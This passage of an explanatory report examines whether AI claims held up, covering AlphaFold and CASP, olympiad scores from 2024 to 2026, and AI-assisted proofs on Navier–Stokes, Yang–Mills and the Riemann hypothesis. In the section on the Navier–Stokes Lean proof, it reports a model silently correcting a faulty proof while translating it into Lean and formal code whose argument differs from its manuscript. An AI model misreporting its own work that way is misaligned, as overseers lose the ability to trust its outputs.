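DeepMind published its methods and code in 2021, so outsiders could run the system, as Terwilliger's team did. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) also set up the free *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, which now offers more than 260 million predictions. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* reports the addition of almost two million predicted complexes. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

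The company was less open with AlphaFold 3, which extends the predictions to DNA, RNA and small molecules. It published the paper in May 2024 without the code, which it released for academic use that November. Until then, outsiders had to rely on a web server with restrictions on its use. CASP16, held that year, could still include AlphaFold 3 for comparison.

Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that accuracy on single proteins had barely changed since 2022, probably because it had reached the limit set by measurement error. Progress in other areas was very uneven.

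For protein complexes, the organisers score how well a model reproduces the contacts between the parts, where 1 is perfect. The best models averaged about 0.8, after a large improvement in 2022. Antibodies bound to their targets remained difficult, and even one group's impressive entry did poorly on three of eight of these complexes.

AlphaFold 3 comfortably beat every group that entered at predicting the structures of small molecules bound to proteins, which are central to drug design. Its median error was just over 1 Å. The organisers think chemists would want an error below 1 Å, and roughly half the predictions would meet that standard. The test was also relatively easy, since related structures were available for many of the molecules. Entrants did much worse at predicting how tightly a molecule binds. Their rankings reached a Kendall's tau of 0.42, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0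 is no better than chance. Ignoring ties, that means about 71% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving entrants the measured structures did not help.

RNA was the clearest failure. Almost all the predictions were poor when no related structure was available, and the best AI methods did no better than traditional ones. The most likely reason is a shortage of training data, because laboratories have measured far fewer RNA structures than protein structures. The organisers of CASP, the contest that gave AlphaFold its credibility, now openly reject claims that deep learning has solved the problem for RNA and DNA.

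For CASP17, in 2026, the organisers deliberately concentrated on the areas where AI methods had struggled. The first news came from the conference in Rome at the end of November. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) wrote that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had come first in several categories, including antibody and other immune complexes. The report gives rankings but no accuracy scores. A team can win a category in which every entry is poor, so it is too early to tell from the rankings whether AI methods have begun to solve the harder problems.

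### Why the 2020 result was credible at once

Readers could believe the 2020 result on the day it came out without trusting DeepMind. The structures were not public, so AlphaFold could not have learned them. CASP's organisers chose the proteins, and its assessors scored the predictions on a scale familiar from 13 earlier rounds. Nearly a hundred rival groups had worked on the same problems, and their results showed how hard the problems were. DeepMind could not quietly drop its failures, because CASP publishes them.

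Most of the claims that did not hold up had few of these protections. For example, Cognition chose Devin's job itself, and the A-Lab used its own software to evaluate its compounds. CASP would be hard to copy in some fields. A blind contest on new drugs would have to wait years for clinical trial results, and open mathematical problems have no known answers to withhold from contestants.

CASP also needs a constant supply of unpublished structures to test predictions against. In 2024, 56 research groups from 15 countries provided them. Few other fields produce so many definite answers, or have so many researchers willing to withhold them for a few months.

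## Did the mathematics olympiad results hold up?

Mathematics contests supply fresh problems with known answers every year, though only a few. The best known, the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), sets six new problems for school students, who write full proofs in two timed sessions using only pen and paper. Each problem is worth 7 points, for a total of 42. Roughly 8% of contestants win gold, so the score needed for gold depends on the year. It was 29 in 2024 and 2026, and 35 in 2025.

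AI companies announced a silver-level score in 2024, gold-level scores in 2025 and perfect scores in 2026. The proofs behind the silver and gold claims were correct. Most doubts have been about how the systems produced them, who marked them, and how much people can infer about an AI system from an olympiad medal.

### How the olympiad marks a proof

Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, was also one of the olympiad's markers, called coordinators, in 2024 and 2025. His blog post *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025) describes the marking. The coordinators for each problem try to solve it themselves, then write a marking scheme that gives points for partial progress. They and the national team leaders read the students' scripts separately, then meet to agree on each score. The leaders argue for their students, while the coordinators try to keep the marking consistent between countries.

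The marking schemes are not public, which makes it hard to compare an AI system with the students. A few weeks before the 2025 contest, the British mathematician Joseph Myers argued in a chat archived by the Lean community (2025) that a proper comparison needs the same schemes. He wrote that developers should therefore have asked the organisers to let coordinators mark the AI systems' work after the students' scripts.

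### Silver in 2024

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had together scored 28 points on that year's olympiad problems, one point short of a gold medal. The systems solved four problems completely and the other two not at all. Joseph Myers and Timothy Gowers, both former olympiad gold medallists, marked the solutions for the company. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean.

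Google DeepMind's 2024 systems did not work under the students' conditions. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, the company's announcement of its 2025 result, Luong and Lockhart (2025) acknowledge that experts had to translate the 2024 problems into formal languages and translate the proofs back. The systems also needed far more time. Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title, quotes the original 2024 announcement, which said that one problem took minutes and others took up to three days.

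Google DeepMind disclosed the translation and the extra time from the start, so a careful reader could see that "silver" described the score and not a performance under contest rules. Hubert and colleagues published a peer-reviewed account of AlphaProof in *Nature* more than a year later.

### Two gold scores in 2025

A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported 35 points, with full marks on problems 1 to 5 and no points on problem 6. Both said their models worked in ordinary language, within the students' time limits and without human translators.

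IMO coordinators marked Google DeepMind's proofs. Gregor Dolinar, the olympiad's president, confirmed the score and said that the graders had found the solutions clear and precise. The company said that the olympiad's review did not cover its system or processes, so readers had to trust Google DeepMind about how its model had produced the proofs. Marcus and Davis (2025), in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, wrote that the model ran under the IMO's supervision, but the company did not claim this in its own statement. The company did disclose that it had specially prepared the model by training it further on mathematical problems, giving it a collection of good solutions, and putting general hints about olympiad problems in its instructions.

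Wei said that the three former medallists who marked OpenAI's proofs had to agree unanimously on each score. OpenAI's score of 35 was exactly the threshold for gold, so losing a single point on any of the five problems would have meant silver instead of gold. Chen, who marked problem 3 that year, recalls a harsh marking scheme. OpenAI's proofs were also harder to mark than Google DeepMind's. According to *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, a forum discussion, clean proofs that follow an expected route are quick to grade, while messy or unusual ones need much more work. On problem 2, OpenAI's model wrote more than 300 lines of algebra, while Google DeepMind's gave a classical geometric argument.

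However, OpenAI published its proofs at once, so anyone with the right training could check them. Marcus and Davis, who are critical of AI hype, accepted all five as correct, and Epoch AI wrote that the two companies' models had solved the problems with no logical gaps. OpenAI's score is therefore unofficial but well supported.

The companies also quarrelled over timing. OpenAI announced its result on Saturday 19 July, soon after the closing ceremony. *IMO 2025*, written by a grader, complains angrily that an AI company took attention from the students within an hour of their receiving medals. It also describes employees of another company approaching graders at dinner that evening, with laptops, to ask for marks on the spot. Google DeepMind waited until Monday. Hassabis said that the IMO's board had originally asked all AI labs to hold their results until independent experts had verified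 them and the students had received the recognition they deserved. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, replied that a board member had asked his company only to wait until after the ceremony, and that nobody had requested a later date. Willison reproduces both statements.

Hassabis and Brown may both have been telling the truth. According to The Express Tribune, the olympiad had asked the companies whose results it certified to publish on 28 July, and Hassabis said that Google DeepMind later received permission to publish earlier. OpenAI was not one of those companies. Brown said that OpenAI had declined an invitation to a version of the contest in Lean, and that nobody had invited it to one in ordinary language. The dispute is more about OpenAI's courtesy than about whether its proofs were correct, though if the company had entered officially, readers would not have had to ask who marked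 them.

### Why the public models did so badly

Publicly available models, however, scored poorly in tests. In March 2025, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues published *Proof or Bluff*, a test of leading models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, a national contest in the same format. Human judges gave the first models tested less than 5% of the marks on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released at about the same time, later scored about 25%. Some models cited theorems that don't exist, and others drew a box round an entire proof, as they would round a numerical answer.

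Several of the same researchers run MathArena, and that July they gave the international problems to public models. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, describe a generous procedure. For each answer, a model wrote 32 proofs and judged them in a knockout tournament, and only the winner went to human graders. Each model did this four times for each of the six problems, so it wrote 768 proofs to produce 24 answers. Two graders marked each answer without knowing which model had written it, using a scheme the graders had designed to resemble the olympiad's.

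Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest among the models available before the contest, averaging 13.3 points out of 42, below the 19 required for a bronze medal. OpenAI's o3 averaged 7.0 and xAI's Grok 4 5.0. One judge looked at some of the discarded proofs and guessed that scores would have fallen below 10% without the tournament.

The poor scores and the gold scores were both accurate, because they came from different models. Google DeepMind had given the model it entered extra training, and OpenAI had not released its experimental model. OpenAI's customers could easily have missed the distinction, because the company released GPT-5 in August, less than three weeks after announcing its gold. Someone who started using GPT-5 because of the olympiad news would have got a model that averaged only 16.0 points in MathArena's test, short of bronze even with 32 tries at each answer.

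The harness also seems to explain part of the gap. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the public model that averaged 13.3, could solve the first five problems when their software made it repeatedly check and revise its proofs. Marcus and Davis pointed out that two of the solutions had needed hints specific to the problem, and Epoch AI cautioned that nobody had independently verified the result. If Huang and Yang were roughly right, the public model was capable of much more than it showed in MathArena's test, but an ordinary user who typed in a problem would not have seen that capability.

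Scores also depended heavily on the type of question. GPT-5 averaged 91% on four other contests in MathArena's collection, which ask only for a final answer, such as a number. On the olympiad, which asks for proofs, it got 38%. A company could truthfully advertise the higher figure and still mislead readers about how well its model writes proofs.

### What a gold medal was worth

Some sceptics accepted the gold scores but questioned what they meant. Epoch AI argued that the 2025 problems happened to be poorly suited to measuring progress, because the five that were solved were too easy to reveal a new ability and the sixth was so hard that failing it ruled out only extremely rapid progress. Chen rates olympiad problems for difficulty, with 5 for an easy one and 50 for one he considers brutal. He rated problems 1 to 5 between 5 and 25, and problem 6 at 50. Only one other olympiad since 2000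 had included so many problems at 25 or below. Google DeepMind's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 that spring, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024.

Chen had a similar impression of the contest. He got up at five in the morning to try problem 3 and had a full solution by six, though he normally feels lucky to solve a problem 3 in four and a half hours. He thought the models had improved enormously since 2024 but that comparing them with human medallists was more distracting than helpful.

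Epoch AI did find one real advance, in reliability. Each company's model had only one submission per problem, and a computer can't automatically verify a proof in ordinary language as it can a proof in Lean. Getting five out of five right under those conditions suggests that the models were fairly good at judging whether an argument was sound. This is a smaller claim than "AI has reached gold-medal level", but it may be more useful, because a system that can tell good arguments from bad ones should be easier to rely on in other subjects.

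Marcus and Davis called the results "awfully impressive" but were dismissive of Bubeck's suggestion that they might come to be seen as a "moon-landing moment" for AI. They noted that the models had joined a 45-way tie for 27th place in a contest for high-school students. They also listed information the companies had not disclosed, including how the systems worked, what each problem had cost, and whether the methods would work on anything else. Without that information, they saw little reason to assume that the success would carry over to other kinds of problem. Their caution was fair in July 2025, although the geometry proof that OpenAI announced ten months later makes it hard to argue that AI systems were good only at contests.

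Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, doubted that olympiad skill would be much use in research. Scientific American quotes him recalling that he arrived at Cambridge with his own gold medal and was "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there". Buzzard is surely right that a medal is not a research qualification, but his experience may be a poor guide to what an AI system will do next. A new undergraduate needs years to learn enough mathematics to do research, whereas a large language model has usually been trained on a great deal of mathematics already.

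### Perfect scores in 2026

The July 2026 olympiad in Shanghai drew 666 contestants from 117 teams, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026), and seven contestants scored full marks. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the company behind the social network RedNote, said their systems had also earned full marks. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reported that the companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human intervention and that it had sent its solutions to the organisers for marking.

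The Romanian newspaper Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) says that both perfect scores went through the official process. That is plausible, but the press reports so far appear to rely on the companies' statements. They quote no olympiad official confirming these scores, whereas Dolinar confirmed Google DeepMind's. The companies also announced their own results, so an entrant that did badly may have been able to keep quiet, which CASP entrants cannot do.

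NVIDIA's researchers also officially entered a system, which they describe in far more detail. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that official graders gave it 30 points, one above the threshold for gold. The system used three versions of one model, which wrote 384 proofs of each problem in the first round. Two of the versions then each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 verdicts were favourable. Otherwise it revised the best attempts and tried again, for up to eight rounds. The team released the two versions it had trained, along with the training data, the code and the submitted proofs, so outsiders can check most of the account.

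Moshkov and colleagues also found that AI models marked the proofs too generously. The system's own judges put its score at about 32, as did a separate panel of AI models that marked the proofs afterwards. Both gave too much credit on problems 3 and 6, where the official graders awarded one point each. The overestimate was about two points, and the system had cleared the gold threshold by only one.

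This finding casts doubt on another set of perfect scores. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, reported that four more models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, scored 42 when he gave them the problems. According to Jurnalul, the markers were AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude. Cline, which makes a coding tool, ran its own test, in which the best score from Moonshot's model, Kimi K3, was 35. Differences in the harness might explain the discrepancy, but so might lenient marking.

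| Olympiad | System | Score | Who marked it | Who reported or confirmed the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers | Google DeepMind |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think, advanced version | 35 | IMO coordinators | The IMO's president |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | Three former medallists | OpenAI |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, public version | 13.3 | MathArena's human judges | MathArena |
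| 2026 | Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 each | IMO graders, according to press reports | The two companies |
| 2026 | NVIDIA's system | 30 | IMO graders | NVIDIA's researchers |
| 2026 | Four models in Das's test | 42 each | AI agents | Deedy Das |

The unofficial tests of 2026 all show that public models had improved enormously. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* gives best scores of 42 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 41 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) graded more strictly, giving 7 points for a complete proof and none for a proof that left an essential step unproved. AI models that had not written the proofs audited them, and three past medallists reviewed the audits. Claude Fable 5 still solved all six problems, both in Anthropic's coding agent and in AutoFyn, the harness presented in the report.

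Weaker models depended much more on the harness. GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, averaged 20.7 points in Zhipu's coding agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn, which put the unchanged model above the gold threshold. AutoFyn's developers had an interest in that result, though the lower score is close to the 21 that Cline reported for the same model.

None of these scores is official, but the best public models seem to have caught up with the unreleased models of 2025 within a year. The problems were probably no easier, since students needed six fewer points for gold than in 2025. OpenAI's 2025 announcement gave customers a poor idea of the product they could use that August, but it was a good guide to what public models could do a year later.

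## Did the claims to have solved open mathematical problems hold up?

In 2026 AI companies and their staff claimed to have solved many open problems, including two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems and half of another. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven in 2000 and offers $1 million for each. Olympiad markers can compare a proof with existing solutions, but an open problem has none, so whoever judges a claimed proof has to follow the argument or find another reason to believe it. Most of the claims that outsiders have checked appear to be correct. People disagree much more about who deserves the credit, how much help the AI systems had, and whether anyone has learned anything.

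### What a Lean check certifies

Some of the new proofs are too long for a person to read, so confidence in them depends on Lean, a program that checks proofs. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct, according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science. Mathematicians later adopted it for their own proofs.

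Checking a proof in Lean starts with a formal statement of the theorem. A list of open problems from the American Institute of Mathematics includes such a statement for the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where a particular function equals zero. The statement takes one line because it refers to a definition in Mathlib, the mathematics library that Lean's users share. The word "sorry" follows it, as Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

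A person or an AI system then replaces "sorry" with a proof. Lean passes the proof to its kernel, a small program that checks whether each step follows from the previous ones under fixed logical rules. The kernel makes no statistical guesses, so the check does not rely on a second AI model.

The next step is to check what the proof assumes. Mathlib rests on three standard axioms. Roughly, these are that two statements that imply each other count as equal, that one can choose a member of any non-empty collection, and that one can treat equivalent objects as the same object. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that an author can declare further axioms, which means assuming something instead of proving it. In the worst case, an author could declare the theorem itself as an axiom. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, which also reveals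 any "sorry" hidden in a minor lemma.

The kernel might also have a bug, as Lean has had in the past. Programmers have therefore written other kernels in different languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in another.

Lean's kernel checks only that the proof establishes the statement as typed. Mathematicians still have to read that statement and the definitions behind it to confirm that they express the intended claim. For example, if an author defined "zero" so strictly that no number qualified, a theorem about all zeros would be true and easy to prove but worthless, and Lean would accept it. Checking the statement and definitions is usually far less work than reading the proof, but it can still require a specialist.

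### First Proof

One of the year's earliest tests relied on human referees instead. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted for a week while anyone could try the questions. The questions weren't strictly open, since the mathematicians had solved them, but nobody had published the solutions.

OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems on 14 February. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company said it had first thought its answer to problem 2 was likely correct but now believed it was wrong. It thought five others had a high chance of being right. This was a mild walk-back, because the original claim was hedged and the company named the problem it had failed.

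Because OpenAI's staff helped the model, the five remaining answers don't amount to an unaided score of five out of ten. Staff suggested that it retry strategies that had looked promising, asked it to expand some proofs after experts commented, and in some cases chose the best of several attempts. The company conceded that the process was "not as clean as we would like".

The organisers made the next round much stricter. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes how they tested and graded four systems between March and June: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses from university teams. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, at least one system wrote a proof that the referees considered flawless or in need of only minor revisions for seven of the ten problems. Nine of the survey's authors helped build one of the four systems, a conflict of interest that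 they disclose. No system solved all seven. *ProofCouncil* (2026), the developers' paper on one of the harnesses, reports that their system solved six of the ten problems. It also reports that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved four of the nine problems analysed, with only one query and about $12 per problem.

A third batch followed on 14 October, with a new rule that a wrong proof could lose marks, while a blank answer or an honest partial result scored zero. The rule accounts for the days an expert may need to find the flaw in a plausible wrong proof. Like CASP, First Proof reports failures as well as successes.

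### The unit distance disproof

OpenAI's announcement in May concerned a question Erdős asked in 1946: if you place *n* points in the plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. A carefully rescaled grid gives more, about *n* to the power 1 + *C*/log log *n* for some constant *C*. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that the same would happen for every arrangement.

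For infinitely many values of *n*, the model found arrangements of *n* points with at least *n*¹⁺ᵟ pairs one unit apart, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The conjecture is false because δ doesn't shrink as *n* grows. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. According to OpenAI, the old grid comes from the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, and the model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose symmetries produce more unit distances.

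After outside mathematicians checked the proof by hand, researchers wrote versions of it in Lean. *Beyond the Library* (2026) presents a 14,831-line version that assumes two published theorems cited in the original proof. The researchers compared both theorems with their sources. A separate team's version, about twice as long, assumes the same two theorems. The disproof is therefore as secure as those two older results, and most published mathematics relies on earlier work in the same way.

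Some evidence also suggests that OpenAI's model was not the only one with this ability. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a harness that ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same problem without internet access. After 15 rounds it had a 22-page draft built around the same central idea. This is the developers' own account, and they already knew the conjecture was false when they ran the experiment. Even so, the model seems to have reached a similar answer without being able to look it up.

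The result also passed Thomas Bloom's test, proposed in the companion paper, of whether it had taught mathematicians anything about the problem. His answer was "a moderated yes", because number theory evidently bears on such questions more than anyone had suspected. By August he, Sawin and two colleagues had written a paper disproving another conjecture, one of five follow-up papers listed in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. That post announced ten further results with Lean proofs, which the company said would have cost roughly $2,000 in computation to find at its public prices.

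### Navier–Stokes and the "wrong problem"

The September announcement was on a different scale. Sébastien Bubeck put the cost of computation at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The official prize problem has four versions, labelled A to D. Proving A or B would show that an idealised fluid that starts out moving smoothly always keeps moving smoothly, while proving C or D would show that its speed can become infinite in a finite time, a "blowup". In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI claimed to have proved both C and D. In its construction, a smooth external force pushes a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid forms a shrinking, accelerating vortex whose total energy stays finite.

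Almost nobody outside the company could have read the proof on the day of the announcement, so journalists hedged. Quanta Magazine wrote of what the result would mean if it held up. But the Lean version gave specialists a reason for confidence that a 166-page manuscript alone would not have given them. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official problem statement, said he was "thrilled that the problem was solved".

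Another doubt was whether OpenAI had solved the right problem, because its solution includes an external force that pushes the fluid. Scientific American reported that most experts leave this force out of the equations because they assumed a blowup would occur with or without it. Someone who thought the question was about a fluid left to itself could reasonably feel cheated by OpenAI's solution.

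However, the official statement allows a force in versions C and D, but requires it to be smooth, so a solver can't create infinite speed simply by pushing infinitely hard. OpenAI mentioned the force in its announcement and named the versions it had proved. It had solved the problem Clay posed, though the version without a force remained open. On 11 September Clay said the problem had "apparently been settled" but that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

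### A Lean proof that does not match its paper

The Lean code proves the theorem, but *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 6 October 2026) showed that the code's argument differs in places from the one written in the manuscript. Mathematicians trying to understand the result had good reason to trust the manuscript because it came with a Lean proof, but that trust was partly misplaced.

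They illustrate the problem with a student who claims that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, because it equals (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². The conclusion is true, but the factorisation is wrong, because at *x* = 0 the polynomial equals 1 while the supposed factorisation gives −1. When the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate this proof into Lean, the model corrected the factorisation without noting the change. Lean accepted the corrected version, which did not show that the student's proof was valid.

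In the Navier–Stokes manuscript, one lemma bounds a function and its first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it needs *m* + 5. The manuscript and the code also use different methods to bound a term involving the fluid's pressure, and reach different bounds. The weaker lemma must be sufficient, because the full proof built on it passes Lean's check. But Lean has not checked the manuscript's stronger version, so human referees will have to.

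Bastounis and his colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code describes a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reported that OpenAI confirmed the mismatch between the two and said its models might have come up with two distinct proofs. The company had described the code as a formalisation of the "results presented in" its paper. Strictly, that means only that the code proves the same theorem, but most readers would have expected it to use the same argument too.

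The three researchers also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in translating ordinary mathematical writing into a formal language. This matters less here, because someone can still translate a single paper faithfully. The researchers found the Navier–Stokes discrepancies by comparing the informal and formal versions, with help from GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI could have done the same before publication.

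### Who deserves the credit for Navier–Stokes?

Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had announced their own results about 12 hours before OpenAI. They had found a blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. They had Lean proofs of the three results they released and held back a fourth, on an easier problem related to Navier–Stokes, because its Lean check had not finished.

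Both teams drew heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain who had learned to build a blowup by stacking an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions. The combined force in their construction was too rough to meet Clay's conditions, and the AI-assisted work supplied a smooth one. Fefferman called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story, and nobody involved seems to dispute their importance.

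The dispute is about how OpenAI came to work on the problem and how it treated its rivals. Buckmaster said the company took up Navier–Stokes only after hearing about his work, pressed him to accept publication arrangements that he refused, and twice asked him to drop Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, as a co-author. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work*. OpenAI says it offered a joint announcement. It recognises the pair's priority on the Euler problem with a force and acknowledges that rumours prompted its effort.

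A more serious question is whether OpenAI's system benefited from the pair's unpublished drafts, which they had kept in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster raised the possibility but wrote that he did not know whether it had happened. OpenAI said on 8 September that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work, but that it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said an internal investigation had found that Buckmaster's prompts "could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training".

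The later statement is much stronger than the first, and it rests on an investigation that OpenAI ran itself. Some evidence supports the company, as its agents solved a different version of the Euler problem, with no force. The choice of a forced solution is not suspicious in itself either, because the company says it gave all four official versions of Navier–Stokes to different groups of agents. None of this settles the matter, which is important even to people who have never heard of the Euler equations because, as Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) points out, researchers need to know whether they can safely use these tools for unpublished work.

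The agents produced the mathematics, but OpenAI's own account also shows that its staff managed the search. Staff members chose the problems, moved agents to Navier–Stokes when it looked promising, gave those agents the Euler solution, and used Codex to pass the best ideas from one group to another.

### The October releases

On the day Hansen's team published its findings, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026). Many had Lean proofs, and The Next Web reported the company's warning that the results without them could contain errors. The release is too mixed for a single verdict. Readers can have considerable confidence in a result with a Lean proof once someone has confirmed that the statement proved in Lean matches the claimed result. The other results still need to be refereed.

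Three larger claims followed on 26 October. OpenAI said that its model had proved the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture concerns how small a region can be if it has room for a needle to point in every direction, and mathematicians had previously proved it only in up to three dimensions. OpenAI also said that the model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain kind of logic puzzle. The company released the model's output for both, and at the end of October experts were only beginning to work out what the results meant.

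OpenAI handled its other claim, about Yang–Mills theory, very differently. The theory underlies physicists' account of three of the four fundamental forces. Solving its Millennium Prize Problem requires proving both that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only the existence part. It withheld the 1,147-page proof and asked five outside physicists to decide what to do with it.

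On 10 November the physicists said they were satisfied, Mint reported. They had checked that the statement in the roughly million-line Lean code matched the problem, and they published the code. They did not publish the written proof, which they said they "do not claim to fully understand", and nobody has explained why it remains secret.

Publishing the code answers much of the concern about correctness, because anyone with enough computing power can run it. But the physicists' judgement still matters a lot, because defining what it means for a quantum field theory to exist takes many more definitions than stating the Riemann hypothesis, which leaves more places for a subtle mistake.

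Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, called the proof a "very important milestone". He noted that it builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and guessed that a proof of the mass gap, which has no such groundwork, is "pretty far off". A headline that OpenAI had solved the Yang–Mills problem would therefore be an overclaim, but the company itself claimed to have solved only half of it.

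### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, have a real part of one-half. If he was right, the number of primes below a given size is always as close as possible to the formula that estimates it. Computers had confirmed the pattern for trillions of zeros, but checking them one by one can't prove the conjecture because there are infinitely many.

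On 20 November 2026 Alpöge posted a four-page note saying he believed he had found a proof with Anthropic's Claude. He released it as 175,187 Lean files, containing about 17 million lines of code, rather than as a conventional paper. There were obvious reasons for suspicion, because Alpöge works for Anthropic, which was about to go public, and no human could read the proof.

Within a day, neither fact mattered much to whether the proof was correct, because the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative certified on 21 November that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". Their checks went further than an ordinary run of the kernel. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the other checkers, con-leche and con-ron, have been formally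 proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. The testers also worked from an inert copy, in case the original files contained malicious code.

The formal statement was unusually easy to trust because Alpöge could not have adjusted it to suit his proof. It is identical to the Mathlib definition that *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described more than a year earlier.

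Individual mathematicians repeated the checks. Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all the files compiled on University of Waterloo computers, that the five main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms, and that both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent kernel, accepted the proof. Nanoda checked 1,484,729 declarations. Rubinstein ran the checks with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but he published his scripts so that others could repeat them. Andrew Sutherland of MIT reached the same result and published his own records, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

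The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions. "Generalised Riemann hypothesis" sometimes refers to a much wider class of functions, and the proof does not cover all of them.

Clay still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. The listing is weak evidence about whether the proof is correct, because Clay will not consider a prize until a proof has been published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted it.

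On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version with the same theorem statements but only about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. By the next day, Rubinstein had run it through six kernels, and all of them accepted it.

A complete explanation for people is still missing. Alpöge says that his work with Claude produced more than 250,000 pages, which he has not released. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he admitted having only a limited mastery of some of the mathematics. Rubinstein has written the fullest guide so far, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The 22 November draft is 265 pages long, but it reduces the hypothesis to 13 other statements that it does not prove, so readers still have to rely on the Lean code for those.

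Claude's exact contribution is also unclear. Alpöge says he steered the research towards a promising approach and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He credits it with one specific choice, the length of a chain of mathematical constructions called theta lifts. He has not said which version of Claude he used. His account is generous to the model, and he works for the company that built it, so readers may want to see the working records before deciding how to divide the credit.

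### Navier–Stokes without a force

Alpöge made a second announcement on 20 November, when he and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming a Navier–Stokes blowup with no external force. This would answer the "wrong problem" objection to OpenAI's result. One key step depends on a file of numerical data that they did not release with the paper but promised to release later.

Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that, as of 22 November, nobody outside the team had checked the claim. Nobody could check it fully without the file. Alpöge's success with the Riemann hypothesis may make people more likely to believe him, but the evidence for the two results is very different.

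### Different verdicts on the same proof

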